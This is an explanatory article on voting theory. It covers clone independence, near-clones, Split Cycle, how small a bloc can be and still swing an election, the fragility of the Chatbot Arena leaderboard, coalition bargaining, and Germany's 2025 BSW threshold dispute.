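Instant runoff is independent of clones because it transfers ballots from one clone to another. When a clone drops out, every ballot that ranked it first among the remaining options moves to another clone, if one is still in the contest. The last clone ends up with all the first places a single candidate would have had, and the other options drop out in the same order as before. In the Borda example, B2 has no first places and drops out immediately, so A wins 60 to 40. A two-round runoff doesn't give this protection, because clones can split their first-round votes and all miss the final.

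Freeman, Brill and Conitzer examined rules that repeatedly score the options and eliminate the one with the lowest score. They proved that, among these rules, only the single transferable vote, which is instant runoff when there is one seat, satisfies an independence-of-clones property. Repeatedly eliminating the option with the lowest Borda score, for example, fails this property because duplicates still affect the scores in each round.

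Ranked pairs, which Tideman introduced in the same 1987 paper, takes head-to-head results in order from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with results already accepted. The option at the top of the resulting ranking wins. Suppose A beats B by 1,000 votes, B beats C by 2,000 and C beats A by 3,000. Ranked pairs accepts C over A and then B over C, but rejects A over B, so B wins.

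A clone of A has the same margins against B and C as A does, so adding it repeats results that ranked pairs already uses, and B still wins. An extra opponent matters under Borda because Borda adds up points across all opponents.

Repeated results cause a problem by creating ties in the order of acceptance. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, found that the original rule was independent of clones in all but a few cases, and added a tie-breaking rule to cover the rest. Their tie-breaker relies on one designated voter's ballot, so it doesn't treat all voters alike. Tideman later suggested applying the rule once with each voter in that role and counting every option that wins at least once as a winner.

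Schulze's rule compares chains of head-to-head victories. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin, and one option defeats another if its strongest chain to that option is stronger than the strongest chain back. In the same cycle, B's chain to A through C has a strength of 2,000, while A's direct victory over B has a strength of only 1,000, so B wins again. A chain through a clone has the same margins against outside options as a chain through the original, so clones can't strengthen the chains between other options.

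Independence of clones doesn't determine which clone wins, and a small bloc can still decide it. Suppose 31 voters rank A > A2 > B, 29 rank A2 > A > B, and 40 rank B > A2 > A. Instant runoff eliminates A2 and elects A, even though 69 voters prefer A2 to A. If two of the 31 voters who ranked A first put A2 first instead, A2 wins. Ranked pairs and Schulze elect A2 in both cases because it is the Condorcet winner.

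### Near-clones

Real options are seldom exact clones. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, checked 1,070 Scottish council elections, using only the ballots that ranked every candidate. None contained exact clones, even though parties often ran several candidates. For the closest pair in each election, an average of 24% of voters ranked someone between the two. For the closest pair from different parties, the average was 45%.

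The guarantee can fail even if almost everyone treats two options as clones. Delemazure's example for instant runoff works with these 405 voters.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 100 | A B C D |
| 100 | B A C D |
| 100 | D A B C |
| 101 | C D A B |
| 2 | A D B C |
| 2 | B D A C |

All but four voters rank A and B next to each other. If both run, D drops out first with 100 votes, C drops out next, and A wins. If B withdraws, the two voters in the last row move to D, who now has 102 votes to C's 101, so C drops out first and D beats A by 203 to 202. D also wins if A withdraws and B stays. A party that runs both candidates therefore wins, but two voters make it lose if it runs only one.

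Delemazure proved that with four or more options, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze can all fail in this way, however small the share of voters who separate the two near-clones. With three options and no ties, one of the two near-clones can always withdraw without changing which side wins under ranked pairs or Schulze. The same holds under instant runoff if no more than a third of voters separate them.

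These failures are much rarer in real data than one might expect from the theorem. Delemazure counted two candidates as near-clones if at least 80% of voters ranked them together, then checked whether removing either one changed the result. He ran the same test on 2,581 deliberation exercises, in which five people ranked four group statements that a language model had written from their opinions. The table also gives the share of votes in which the winner would have stayed the same no matter which single loser withdrew.

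| Rule | Scotland, near-clones | Scotland, any loser | Deliberation, near-clones | Deliberation, any loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 94% | 93% | 85% | 90% |
| Ranked pairs | 94% | 98% | 83% | 95% |
| Borda | 84% | 84% | 71% | 78% |
| Plurality | 84% | 68% | 73% | 74% |

Clone-proof rules did better in every column, so the condition is a useful guide even where it doesn't strictly apply. At least one pair of exact clones appeared in 36.5% of the deliberation exercises, compared with 17.3% when Delemazure generated the rankings at random. Small groups choosing among similar texts are therefore more exposed to cloning than large electorates choosing among politicians. Near-duplicates cause a related problem in AI training data.

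Independence of clones also does not stop instant runoff from eliminating a middle option that has too few first-place votes, as happened in Burlington. Wright's candidacy changed the winner there, although he was not a clone of any other candidate.

### Approval and score voting

Under approval voting, the effect of a new option depends on whether voters change their approvals of the other options when it appears. If each voter approves every option that meets a fixed standard, a new option doesn't change the existing totals, so it can win but can't change which of the others is ahead. If grades have a fixed meaning, the same is true of score voting, where voters grade each option and the highest total wins. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns rules that use only rankings.

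However, voters often judge options against the alternatives. Suppose 60 voters approve only A and 40 approve only B. If a much worse option C joins, 30 of A's supporters may decide to approve B too. B then wins with 70 approvals to A's 60, which makes C a spoiler. The same can happen with scores from 0 to 10. If all voters give 10 to their favourite and 0 to the other option, A leads B by 600 to 400. Once C joins and gets the zeros, A's supporters might raise B to 8 while B's supporters raise A only to 3. B then wins by 880 to 720.

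Fixed standards avoid this, but they can make the majority's favorite lose even when there are only two options. If 60 voters prefer A but find both acceptable, and 40 accept only B, B wins by 100 approvals to 60. A's supporters could elect A by withdrawing their approval from B, but that would mean abandoning their fixed standard. Approval and score voting therefore can't guarantee both independence from losing options and majority rule in a two-way contest.

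### Stability for winners

*Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes a condition called stability for winners, which covers spoilers who aren't clones. If A would win without B, and more voters prefer A to B than B to A, then A should still win when B joins. This covers Burlington, where Montroll would have won without Wright and more voters preferred Montroll to Wright than the reverse. It also covers Florida in 2000, assuming that more voters preferred Gore to Nader.

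The condition still lets some losing options change the winner. In the cycle with margins of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, B wins, but A would beat B if C withdrew. Holliday and Pacuit accept this because C beats A head-to-head, which gives the group a reason to reconsider A. A rule that barred every such change would have to ignore C whenever C lost, and could not settle a cycle consistently.

Instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze all violate stability for winners. In one of Holliday and Pacuit's examples, ranked pairs accepts A over B, B over C and C over D. It then rejects D's victory over A, which would complete a cycle, so A wins. When a fifth option, E, joins, it loses to A head-to-head, but C beats E and E beats B, both by large margins, so ranked pairs has to reject B's victory over C. That breaks the chain from A to D, and the rule can accept D's victory over A. C wins, although a majority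 prefers A to E.

Holliday and Pacuit's own rule, Split Cycle, first identifies the victories with the smallest margin in each cycle, then discards them all at once. The remaining victories count as defeats for the losing options, and any option with no defeats wins. At least one option always wins, because no cycles remain.

Adding B doesn't change the margins between existing options. It can create new cycles but can't remove old ones, so the rule discards at least as many of the old victories as before. Existing options that didn't defeat A before still don't, and B can't defeat A because it lost to A head-to-head, so A remains a winner.

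A may not remain the only winner, though. Adding B can cause Split Cycle to discard the victory that had eliminated another option, and that option then ties with A. If a lottery or second vote breaks the tie, A may still lose because B joined. Ties are partly unavoidable. Holliday and Pacuit proved that, with four or more options, no rule can do all of the following: satisfy stability for winners, settle three-way cycles in the usual way, and make ties vanishingly rare as the electorate grows.

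Their simulations suggest that Split Cycle produces few extra ties when there are few options. In very large electorates with random rankings, it leaves an average of 1.01 winners with four options, 1.16 with ten and 1.62 with thirty. With seven options and up to a few thousand voters, it produces ties in only about 1% more profiles than Schulze. In seven-option contests where Schulze leaves fewer winners than Split Cycle, Schulze violates stability for winners more than half the time.

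Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the group breaks ties. A committee can hold another vote, but a public election usually needs an immediate result. Ranked pairs can be difficult to compute, and Holliday and Pacuit could test it only with six or seven options and about 100 voters at most. Under both ranked pairs and Schulze, adding voters who rank the winning option first can make it lose, a defect that Split Cycle avoids.

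### Small blocs in a cycle

Ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle all elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, and removing any loser then doesn't change the result. Spoilers affect these rules only when majorities form a cycle. With three options and no ties, all three rules then discard the narrowest majority, so a bloc that changes which majority is narrowest can change the winner.

| Voters | Ranking |
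|---|---|
| 35 | A B C |
| 33 | B C A |
| 32 | C A B |

A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35. A wins because its loss to C is the narrowest of the three. B's supporters rank A last, and four of them can prevent A's win by ranking C above B. C's loss to B then shrinks to 64 to 36, which is now the narrowest, so C wins.

A's supporters now have the outcome they like least. If four of them rank B first, A's majority over B falls to 63 to 37 and B wins. Three of C's supporters can then elect A by ranking A first, because that cuts C's majority over A to 62 to 38. Each time, a bloc of 3% or 4% changes the winner without reversing any head-to-head result, even though the majorities are almost two to one.

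The cycle in the 2021 Minneapolis council race shows how this could happen in a real election. All three rules would have elected Arab by discarding the narrowest result in the cycle, Worlobah's 15-vote victory over Arab. If 30 voters who ranked Gordon first, Worlobah second and Arab third had moved Worlobah to first place, Gordon's lead over Worlobah would have fallen from 73 votes to 13. The rules would then have discarded that result instead, so changing about 0.3% of the ballots would have elected Worlobah.

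## How small can a bloc be and still change the result?

Under almost any voting rule for three or more options, a single voter can change the result for some combinations of ballots. How often a bloc of a given size can do so depends on the number of voters and how evenly they divide. In Minneapolis, 30 of roughly 10,000 voters could have changed the winner, but that race is well known because it was so close.

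### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that strategic voting is almost unavoidable. Their theorem covers rules that use voters' rankings, without chance, to pick one winner from at least three options that can win. Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator or, in at least one profile, some voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. In the hiring committee's Borda count, for example, one member of the group of 3 elected *c* by moving *d* to last place. A different rule would have removed that opportunity but created others.

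The theorem depends on its conditions. With two options, majority rule gives nobody a reason to misreport. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice also gives nobody a reason to misreport, although it can elect an option that 99% of voters rank last. The theorem also assumes that voters can hold any ranking. If the options instead lie on a line, like possible tax rates, and every voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, the group can elect the median voter's favourite and nobody gains by misreporting. Theorists call these preferences single-peaked, and *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (Walsh, 2009) mentions them as an exception.

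The theorem guarantees only that at least one such profile exists, and that profile might never occur in practice. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2023) reviews attempts to measure how common these profiles are under impartial culture, where all rankings are equally likely. Earlier work proved that, for rules that aren't close to a dictatorship, the chance is at least a constant times 1/*n*⁶⁷, where *n* is the number of voters. With 1,000 voters, 1/*n*⁶⁷ is 10⁻²⁰¹. The chance is much higher for the rules people use.

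### Changing the winner, gaining from it and choosing the winner

A bloc that can change the winner may not want to, and may not be able to elect its favorite option. Suppose 100 people vote under plurality, with 40 for A, 35 for B and 25 for C.

| What the bloc can do | Smallest bloc | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the winner | 3 | A's supporters |
| Get a winner it prefers | 6 | C's supporters who prefer B to A |
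| Elect any of the three options | 9 | 7 of A's supporters and 2 of B's |

If three of A's supporters switch to B, B wins 38 to 37. The margin of victory, the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by voting differently, is therefore 3. But those three would be voting out their own favourite. If six of C's supporters who prefer B to A switch to B, they gain, because B then wins 41 to 40. The bloc of nine can elect C with 34 votes to 33 for each of the others, switch to B and elect B, or leave A in place.

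The answer also depends on who belongs to the bloc. Three of A's supporters can change the winner, but three of C's can't. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2018) therefore distinguishes the chance that some bloc of a given size can change the result from the chance that a particular bloc can. An election auditor needs to know whether any small set of errors could have changed the result, while a party with a fixed membership needs to know what its own members can do.

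### The square-root scale

In a large electorate with no overall favourite, the gaps between options are typically about the square root of the number of voters. Under plurality with three options and impartial culture, each voter is equally likely to increase A's lead over B by one, reduce it by one or leave it unchanged. The increases and reductions mostly cancel out, and the lead has a standard deviation of √(2*n*/3), or about 0.82√*n*. That is 26 votes with 1,000 voters and 816 with 1,000,000, so making the electorate 1,000 times larger makes the typical gap only about 32 times larger.

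A bloc much smaller than √*n* can therefore change the result only in an unusually close contest, while one much larger than √*n* almost always can. Procaccia and Rosenschein proved this in 2007 for most rules that award points by position. As the electorate grows, a bloc's chance of changing the winner approaches zero if the bloc grows more slowly than √*n*, and its chance of being able to elect any option approaches one if it grows faster. Xia and Conitzer extended the result in 2008 to nearly all common voting rules, including instant runoff and Copeland.

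However, a small bloc's power can decline very slowly as the electorate grows. Suppose a bloc has *n* to the power 0.4 members in an electorate of *n* voters, which is 251 members in an electorate of a million. Xia and Conitzer's upper limit on its chance of changing the result is proportional to *n* to the power −0.1, so the electorate has to become 1,024 times larger before that limit halves.

These results didn't cover blocs of about √*n* voters. Mossel and colleagues considered a bloc of *c*√*n* voters and proved that, for almost all common rules, its chance of success rises smoothly from zero to one as *c* increases, with no sudden jump at a critical size. They assume that voters choose their rankings independently with the same probabilities, that every ranking is possible, and that every option has a real chance of winning.

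Part of the proof shows why √*n* appears under so many different rules. For each election, count the fewest ballots that would have to change for A to win. Changing one ballot changes this count by at most one, so in a random electorate the count rarely differs from its average by more than a few times √*n*. But A already wins a fixed share of elections, and in those the count is zero, so the average must also be at most a few times √*n*. The same is true of every option, so almost every election is within a few times √*n* ballots of electing any of them. A large enough bloc contains voters with every ranking, so its members can make whichever changes are needed.

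The proof's explicit guarantee is much too cautious to be useful. For a 95% chance of being able to elect any of three options under impartial culture, its formula requires about 464√*n* voters, which is 464,000 out of a million. Simulations suggest that far fewer are enough. Walsh studied the veto rule, under which each voter votes against one option and the option with the fewest votes against it wins. With three options and votes of varying weight, a bloc of *B* voters could elect a chosen option with a probability of about

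$$1-\tfrac{2}{3}e^{-B/\sqrt n}$$

where *n* is the number of other voters. This is 33% without a bloc, 75% for a bloc of √*n* and 97% for a bloc three times that size. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, found that a bloc of about √*n* voters casting identical ballots could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time under instant runoff. Those elections had as many candidates as there were voters outside the bloc.

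### 1,000 and 1,000,000 voters

Xia proved a more precise result. Under impartial culture, the chance that some bloc of *B* voters could change the winner is of the order of

$$\min\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt n},\,1\right)$$

for plurality, Borda, instant runoff, Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze. The formula also gives the order of the chance that some bloc of at most *B* voters could gain by misreporting. "Of the order of" means that the true chance is always between two fixed multiples of the formula, which depend on the rule and the number of options.

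For plurality with three options, we can calculate the multiple by treating the vote totals as normally distributed. The chance that some small bloc could change the winner is about 2.9 × *B*/√*n*, and it levels off as it approaches 100%.

| Size of bloc | *B*/√*n*, 1,000 voters | Chance | *B*/√*n*, 1,000,000 voters | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 9% | 0.001 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 70% | 0.01 | 3% |
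| 100 | 3.2 | Almost 100% | 0.1 | 27% |
| 1,000 | Whole electorate | | 1 | Over 99% |

In an electorate of 1,000, about the size of some public panels that have voted on rules for AI, some group of ten people could change the winner in 70% of elections. In an electorate of a million, it takes a group of about 316 to be able to do so as often, which is 0.03% of the voters instead of 1%.

A small bloc is only about half as likely to be able to gain. Its members must be supporters of the third-placed option who prefer the runner-up to the leader, and each one who switches to the runner-up narrows the gap by one vote. A supporter of the leader who switches to the runner-up narrows it by two, because the leader also loses a vote.

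Electing the option in last place is much harder. Xia found that, with *n* voters and *m* options, the chance that some bloc of *B* voters could gain by doing this is of the order of (*B*/√*n*) to the power *m* − 1, provided *B* is at least some fixed minimum and less than √*n*. This holds for every rule that awards points by position except veto, under which no bloc can ever gain this way. The chance is low because all the options have to be close together. With three options, a bloc of 100 in an electorate of a million has a chance of the order of 1%, compared with 10% for changing the winner. With five options, the chance is of the order of 0.01%.

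### The same scale with two options

The square-root scale also holds with only two options. If *n* voters choose between them by flipping coins, the winner's lead is typically about √*n*, and the chance that some small bloc of *B* voters could change the result is about 1.6 × *B*/√*n*. Under plurality, adding a third option raises the multiple from 1.6 to 2.9, but the chance remains proportional to *B*/√*n*. A single voter's Penrose-Banzhaf index also falls in proportion to 1/√*n* when all votes have equal weight.

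A third option changes the incentive to misreport preferences, because supporters of a trailing option can then gain by switching to the runner-up. The square-root results are therefore poor evidence that adding options makes small blocs decisive.

### When voters favour one option

These figures assume an evenly balanced electorate, and even a modest lean towards one option makes a small bloc much less likely to change the result. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) uses a model in which each voter adopts one favoured ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. If θ is 10% and the favoured ranking is A B C, A gets 40% of first choices on average, and B and C get 30% each.

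With 1,000 voters, A's expected lead over B is 100 votes, with a standard deviation of 26. With a million voters, the expected lead is 100,000 and the standard deviation is 831. Under plurality, about 5% of voters must switch from A to B to change the winner, however large the electorate is. A bloc of C's supporters needs about 10% of all voters to gain by switching to B. Xia proved that in unbalanced electorates like this one, the chance that a much smaller bloc could change the result falls exponentially as the electorate grows.

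If enough voters share the favoured ranking, no bloc of any size can gain. Under plurality with three options, the voters who prefer B to A make up (1 − θ)/2 of the electorate, and A's share of first choices is θ + (1 − θ)/3. These are equal when θ is 1/7, or 14%. Above that, B loses even if everyone who prefers B to A votes for B. Durand calculated the corresponding threshold for each of the standard rules that use rankings. In a large electorate, some bloc can almost certainly gain if θ is below the threshold, and almost certainly none can if it is above.

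| Rule | Three options | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0% | 0% |
| Two-round runoff | 0% | 9% |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle | 14% | 14% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% |
| Copeland | Depends on tie-breaking | 25% |
| Borda | 25% | 50% |

Of the rules in the table, instant runoff resists small blocs best, because any lean in a large electorate is enough to protect it. Borda is the most vulnerable, and becomes more so as options are added.

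The model is very simple, but Durand found that it correctly predicted the order of most rules in tests on Netflix film ratings and real ranked elections with five options. In the Netflix data, some bloc could gain under instant runoff in fewer than 12% of profiles, whatever the number of options. This figure doesn't measure how often small blocs can change the result, because the test counts blocs of any size and only those that gain.

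Real elections usually lean one way. Gelman and colleagues found that margins shrink much more slowly than 1/√*n* as electorates grow, so most large elections aren't close enough for a bloc of √*n* voters to matter. Florida in 2000 was an exception, because Bush's 537-vote lead was far below the square root of its 6 million votes (about 2,450). In Burlington and Alaska, the blocs that could have gained by compromise voting had to be four to six times √*n*, even though both contests are known for their sensitivity to small changes.

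### A leaderboard of language models

The same question arises when people rank AI systems. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two language models and say which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, uses these comparisons to give each language model a score. The difference between two scores gives the chance that one language model beats the other. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of comparisons whose removal would change which language model ranks first. The table shows their results for human judges, with the square root of the number of comparisons as a rough yardstick.

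| Leaderboard | Comparisons | Removed to change first place | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 240 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 102 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 173 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 156 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 58 |

In a historical Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two comparisons, or 0.003% of the total, moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those two comparisons, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such an upset has a large effect on the scores. When a model with a 95% chance of winning loses, its score falls nearly twice as much as it would after losing an even match.

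MT-bench was much less sensitive. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions explain this, although they also found that a leaderboard's sensitivity depends on how close the top scores are. The search uses an approximation to choose which comparisons to remove, then recalculates the ranking without them. A smaller set might also have worked, so the counts are upper limits.

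Like calculating a margin of victory, finding the two most influential comparisons after the event doesn't show that any two users could have changed the ranking. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's comparisons (about 575), the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. The leaderboard also publishes rankings that allow for statistical uncertainty, in which models with overlapping ranges can share a place. Changing which models were first in those rankings required removing 29 comparisons.

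Two nearly tied models may be about equally good, in which case their order matters little to users. It matters more to developers, who have a reason to influence the ranking. They can do this by adding votes, without finding the most influential existing ones. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Min and others in which a few hundred manipulated votes, out of 1.7 million, were enough to change the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking.

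## Why can a small party decide who governs under proportional representation?

Proportional representation reduces vote splitting by giving each party seats in line with its votes. Two similar parties with 15% of the vote each win about as many seats between them as a single party with 30% would. A group that only wants to pick several options can stop there. But a parliament usually has to support one government, and if no party has a majority, the parties must bargain over who forms it, and a party with very few seats can be decisive.

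### The same three seats

The table describes a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 make a majority and each party votes as a bloc. Its last column gives the Penrose-Banzhaf index of a party with 3 seats, which is the chance that its vote decides the outcome if the other parties vote at random.

| Seats | Smallest possible majorities | Index of a party with 3 seats |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 48, 3 | Any two parties | 1/2 |
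| 50, 47, 3 | The 50 with either other party | 1/4 |
| 48, 46, 3, 3 | The 48 with any other party, or the other three together | 1/4 |
| 51, 46, 3 | The 51 alone | 0 |

With 49, 48 and 3 seats, all three parties have the same power index. If the largest takes two seats from the second, it can govern alone, and the party with 46 seats is then as powerless as the party with 3. The smallest party still has the same number of seats, but its leverage depends on how all the seats are distributed, so its vote share alone is a poor measure of its power.

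### What a small partner can expect

Being needed for a majority doesn't determine what a party gets in return. In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that coalition partners divide the rewards in proportion to what each contributes. For governments, Gamson's law means that a party's share of cabinet posts should match its share of the coalition's seats. If the parties with 49 and 3 seats govern together, the smaller one contributes 3 of 52 seats and should get 5.8% of the posts, or about one in a cabinet of 20. The party of 49 would keep 94% of the posts, compared with 51% if it governed with the party of 48, so the small party is an attractive partner and should often be in government, though with few posts.

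In David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 bargaining model, the small party gets much more. One party, drawn at random, proposes how to divide the rewards. If parties with a majority of seats accept, the bargaining ends. Otherwise, another draw decides who proposes next.

Suppose each of the three parties is equally likely to propose and delay doesn't shrink the rewards. Any two parties can form a majority, so each party can expect a third of the rewards if talks start again. The proposer therefore needs to offer one party a third, can offer the other nothing, and keeps two thirds. If delay shrinks the rewards to a fraction δ of their value, the offer falls to δ/3. The number of seats each party holds doesn't matter as long as none has a majority.

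In practice, large parties usually lead the negotiations. Suppose instead that each party's chance of proposing equals its share of seats. The party of 3 then proposes only 3% of the time, but if delay is still free, it can still expect a third of the rewards, because the larger parties choose it as their partner 94% of the time:

$$0.03\times\tfrac{2}{3}+0.94\times\tfrac{1}{3}=\tfrac{1}{3}$$

If the small party accepted less than its rival would, parties proposing a coalition would always choose it. Being chosen so often would raise what it could expect from further talks, so it would demand more for its support.

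### Cabinets and laboratory experiments

Real cabinets look much more like Gamson's prediction. Eric Browne and Mark Franklin tested it in 1973 on western European governments of the 1950s and 1960s, and found an almost perfect correlation between a party's share of the coalition's parliamentary seats and its share of cabinet posts. Germany's current government also fits. When it took office in May 2025, the Social Democrats (SPD) held 37% of the coalition's seats and got 7 of 18 cabinet posts, or 39%. The CSU, the Bavarian sister party of the conservative CDU, held 13% of the seats and got 3 posts, or 17%.

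Paul Warwick and James Druckman (2006) called the conflict between this evidence and bargaining theory the portfolio allocation paradox. But they also found that parties with more bargaining power than their size suggests were substantially more likely to get more than a proportional share. Cutler and colleagues (2016), in *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi party systems*, modelled government formation and the division of posts together. Bargaining theory helped to predict which parties entered government, but the partners then divided posts roughly in proportion to their seats. A small party's leverage may therefore matter more for getting into government than for what it receives there.

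One possible explanation is that groups within parties can also bring a government down. A coalition with 52 seats loses its majority if any two members of its larger party rebel, so it needs their support as well as the small party's. A bargaining model that includes every such group predicts mostly proportional shares, with a slight advantage for small parties.

Laboratory experiments can separate a party's size from its bargaining power, which is hard to do with real governments. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol, and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* describes an experiment in which three voting blocs, none with a majority, divided a sum of money. The Baron-Ferejohn model predicted how behaviour changed between treatments better than Gamson's law did. But proposers had a much smaller advantage than the model predicts, because partners refused small offers. Baranski and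 Morton, in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*, pooled all the majority-rule experiments on the model up to 2018 and likewise found little support for its prediction of the proposer's share.

The three-bloc experiment also casts doubt on how researchers interpret the cabinet data. When larger blocs were more likely to propose, the usual statistical tests seemed to support Gamson's law, even on simulated data from players who followed the Baron-Ferejohn model exactly. Proposers get more than their partners in that model, so if large parties propose more often, size and rewards are correlated even though size doesn't directly affect how much a partner gets for its support.

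A high correlation can also hide large differences for small parties. A party that contributes 3 of a coalition's 52 seats and gets 2 of its 20 posts has 1.7 times its proportional share, but the difference is only 4 percentage points. *Refining Gamson*, a study in the journal Political Analysis, analyses ratios between parties' shares to address this kind of problem. In its summary, Bocconi University concludes that Gamson's law may be far less solid than researchers had thought. Counts of posts also leave out policy, which may be what a small party most wants from a coalition.

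### Partners, ideology and voters

A small party can't demand much if its partner can form a majority without it. In the 49-48-3 parliament, the two large parties can always govern together. If a second party with 3 seats enters and the larger parties fall to 48 and 46, the largest can also form a majority with either small party, so it can make them compete to join it.

Ideology can remove these alternatives. If the parties of 49 and 48 refuse to work together, every majority includes the party of 3, which can ask each of them for a better offer. But if the small party will work only with the party of 49, it can't threaten to join the party of 48. The party of 49 then belongs to every possible majority and has the stronger position.

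A large party can have no leverage if nobody will work with it. In Germany's February 2025 election, the far-right AfD came second with 152 of 630 seats. The CDU and CSU, which sit together in parliament, could form a majority with either the AfD or the SPD. They had already ruled out the AfD, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the SPD. This put the SPD in a much better bargaining position than the AfD, even though it had 32 fewer seats.

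Voters can also punish a party for what it does in government. Germany's liberal FDP joined a coalition with the SPD and the Greens after the 2021 election and lost all its seats in 2025. According to the Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025), its vote fell from 11.4% to 4.3%, while the SPD fell from 25.7% to 16.4% and the Greens from 14.7% to 11.6%. The Greens, the other small partner, lost the smallest proportion of their support, so this election isn't evidence that voters punish small partners more than large ones. But a small party has more to fear from a given loss if it could end up with no seats.

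### Thresholds bring back vote splitting

Germany generally excludes parties with less than 5% of the vote from parliament. Thresholds like this limit the number of small parties that can bargain over a government, but they also bring back vote splitting, a problem that proportional representation is supposed to solve. Two similar parties with 4.9% each would win no seats, but a merged party with the same voters would win about a tenth of them.

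Voters have reason to abandon a party they expect to miss the threshold, just as they abandon trailing candidates under plurality. They may also have reason to vote for a party they like less. If a large party's likely partner is close to the 5% threshold, a few of the large party's supporters can bring a group of allies into parliament by voting for the partner, with almost no loss to their own side.

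Votes for parties that win no seats also make a majority easier to reach. In 2025, 13.7% of German votes went to such parties, so a coalition needed about 43% of all votes for a majority of the seats. The CDU, CSU and SPD together had 44.9%.

### Germany's missing 9,529 votes

BSW, founded by the former Left Party politician Sahra Wagenknecht, came closest to the threshold, with 4.981% of the vote. The Bundestag's *Wahlprüfungsbeschwerde zum Zweitstimmenergebnis der Partei BSW erfolglos* (2026) puts the shortfall at 9,529 votes out of nearly 50 million, assuming the extra votes came from other parties. BSW would have needed 10,031 votes from new voters, because those would also have raised the total and therefore the threshold.

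The Federal Returning Officer (Bundeswahlleiterin) explains in *Bundestagswahl 2025, Heft 2* how Germany allocates seats in the Bundestag. Officials divide each qualifying party's votes by the same number, round the results, and adjust the divisor until the seats add up to 630. On the provisional figures the divisor was 68,100, so 9,529 votes would normally be worth about a seventh of a seat, but at the threshold for qualifying they were worth 34 seats.

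The last column below applies the same method to the final vote totals in the Bundeswahlleiterin's *Korrekturen zum endgültigen Ergebnis im Bundesgebiet*. It assumes that BSW reaches exactly 5% by gaining votes from other parties that missed the threshold.

| Party | Share of votes | Actual seats | Seats with BSW at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 28.5% | 208 | 197 |
| AfD | 20.8% | 152 | 144 |
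| SPD | 16.4% | 120 | 113 |
| Greens | 11.6% | 85 | 80 |
| Left Party | 8.8% | 64 | 61 |
| BSW | 4.981% | 0 | 34 |
| SSW | 0.2% | 1 | 1 |

The SSW represents national minorities and is exempt from the threshold.

A majority is 316 seats. The CDU/CSU and SPD have 328, but they would have had 310 if BSW had entered parliament. They would then have needed a third partner, and the Greens, the Left Party or BSW could each have supplied enough seats. BSW would not necessarily have gained much power, since the two parties could have turned to the Greens instead.

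Very small blocs could have brought this about, such as one in eight of the 76,372 people who voted for Bündnis Deutschland, a minor right-wing party, or 2% of those who voted for an animal protection party.

### The dispute over a recount

BSW claimed that it had already passed the threshold and officials had miscounted its votes. It blamed confusion with Bündnis Deutschland, which had a similar name and was next to it on the ballot paper, and said that officials had wrongly declared other BSW votes invalid. According to the Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Bundesverfassungsgericht lehnt BSW-Wahlbeschwerde ab* (2026), the party estimated from irregularities it had found that about 33,000 votes might have been miscounted, and believed it should have 35 seats.

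The official corrections partly support this. Between the provisional and final counts, BSW gained 4,277 votes and Bündnis Deutschland lost 2,640, while the SPD, with more than three times BSW's vote, gained only 840. The corrections cut BSW's shortfall from about 13,400 votes to 9,529. They show that the first count disadvantaged BSW, but not how many errors remained. Officials may have already found most of the errors, in which case extrapolating from those would greatly overstate how many were left.

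The Federal Constitutional Court refused in March 2025 to order an immediate recount, because German law requires parliament to consider election complaints first. BSW filed an objection in April, and the Bundestag rejected it on 18 December. This procedure gives members of parliament a say over a recount that could unseat some of them. *BSW-Wahlbeschwerde abgelehnt*, in taz, reports that every parliamentary group except the AfD voted against BSW.

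Four voters, including Wagenknecht, then took the case to the Constitutional Court. The court unanimously dismissed their complaint as inadmissible in a decision dated 20 October 2026 and published on 18 November. It held that complainants must present concrete facts pointing to an error that could have affected the seats, even when the result is close, and that these four had offered only suspicions. It also saw the official corrections as evidence that the checks were working. The complainants had submitted statements from 146 people who said they had voted for BSW in districts that recorded no votes for it. The court ruled that these came too late and, in any case, were too few to close the gap.

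There will be no recount. BSW's leaders rejected the ruling, and Wagenknecht said everything suggested that Friedrich Merz, the CDU leader, was wrongly chancellor. But even if BSW did pass 5%, Merz would probably still have led the government, with a third party in it, because the AfD's opponents could not have formed a majority without the CDU/CSU.

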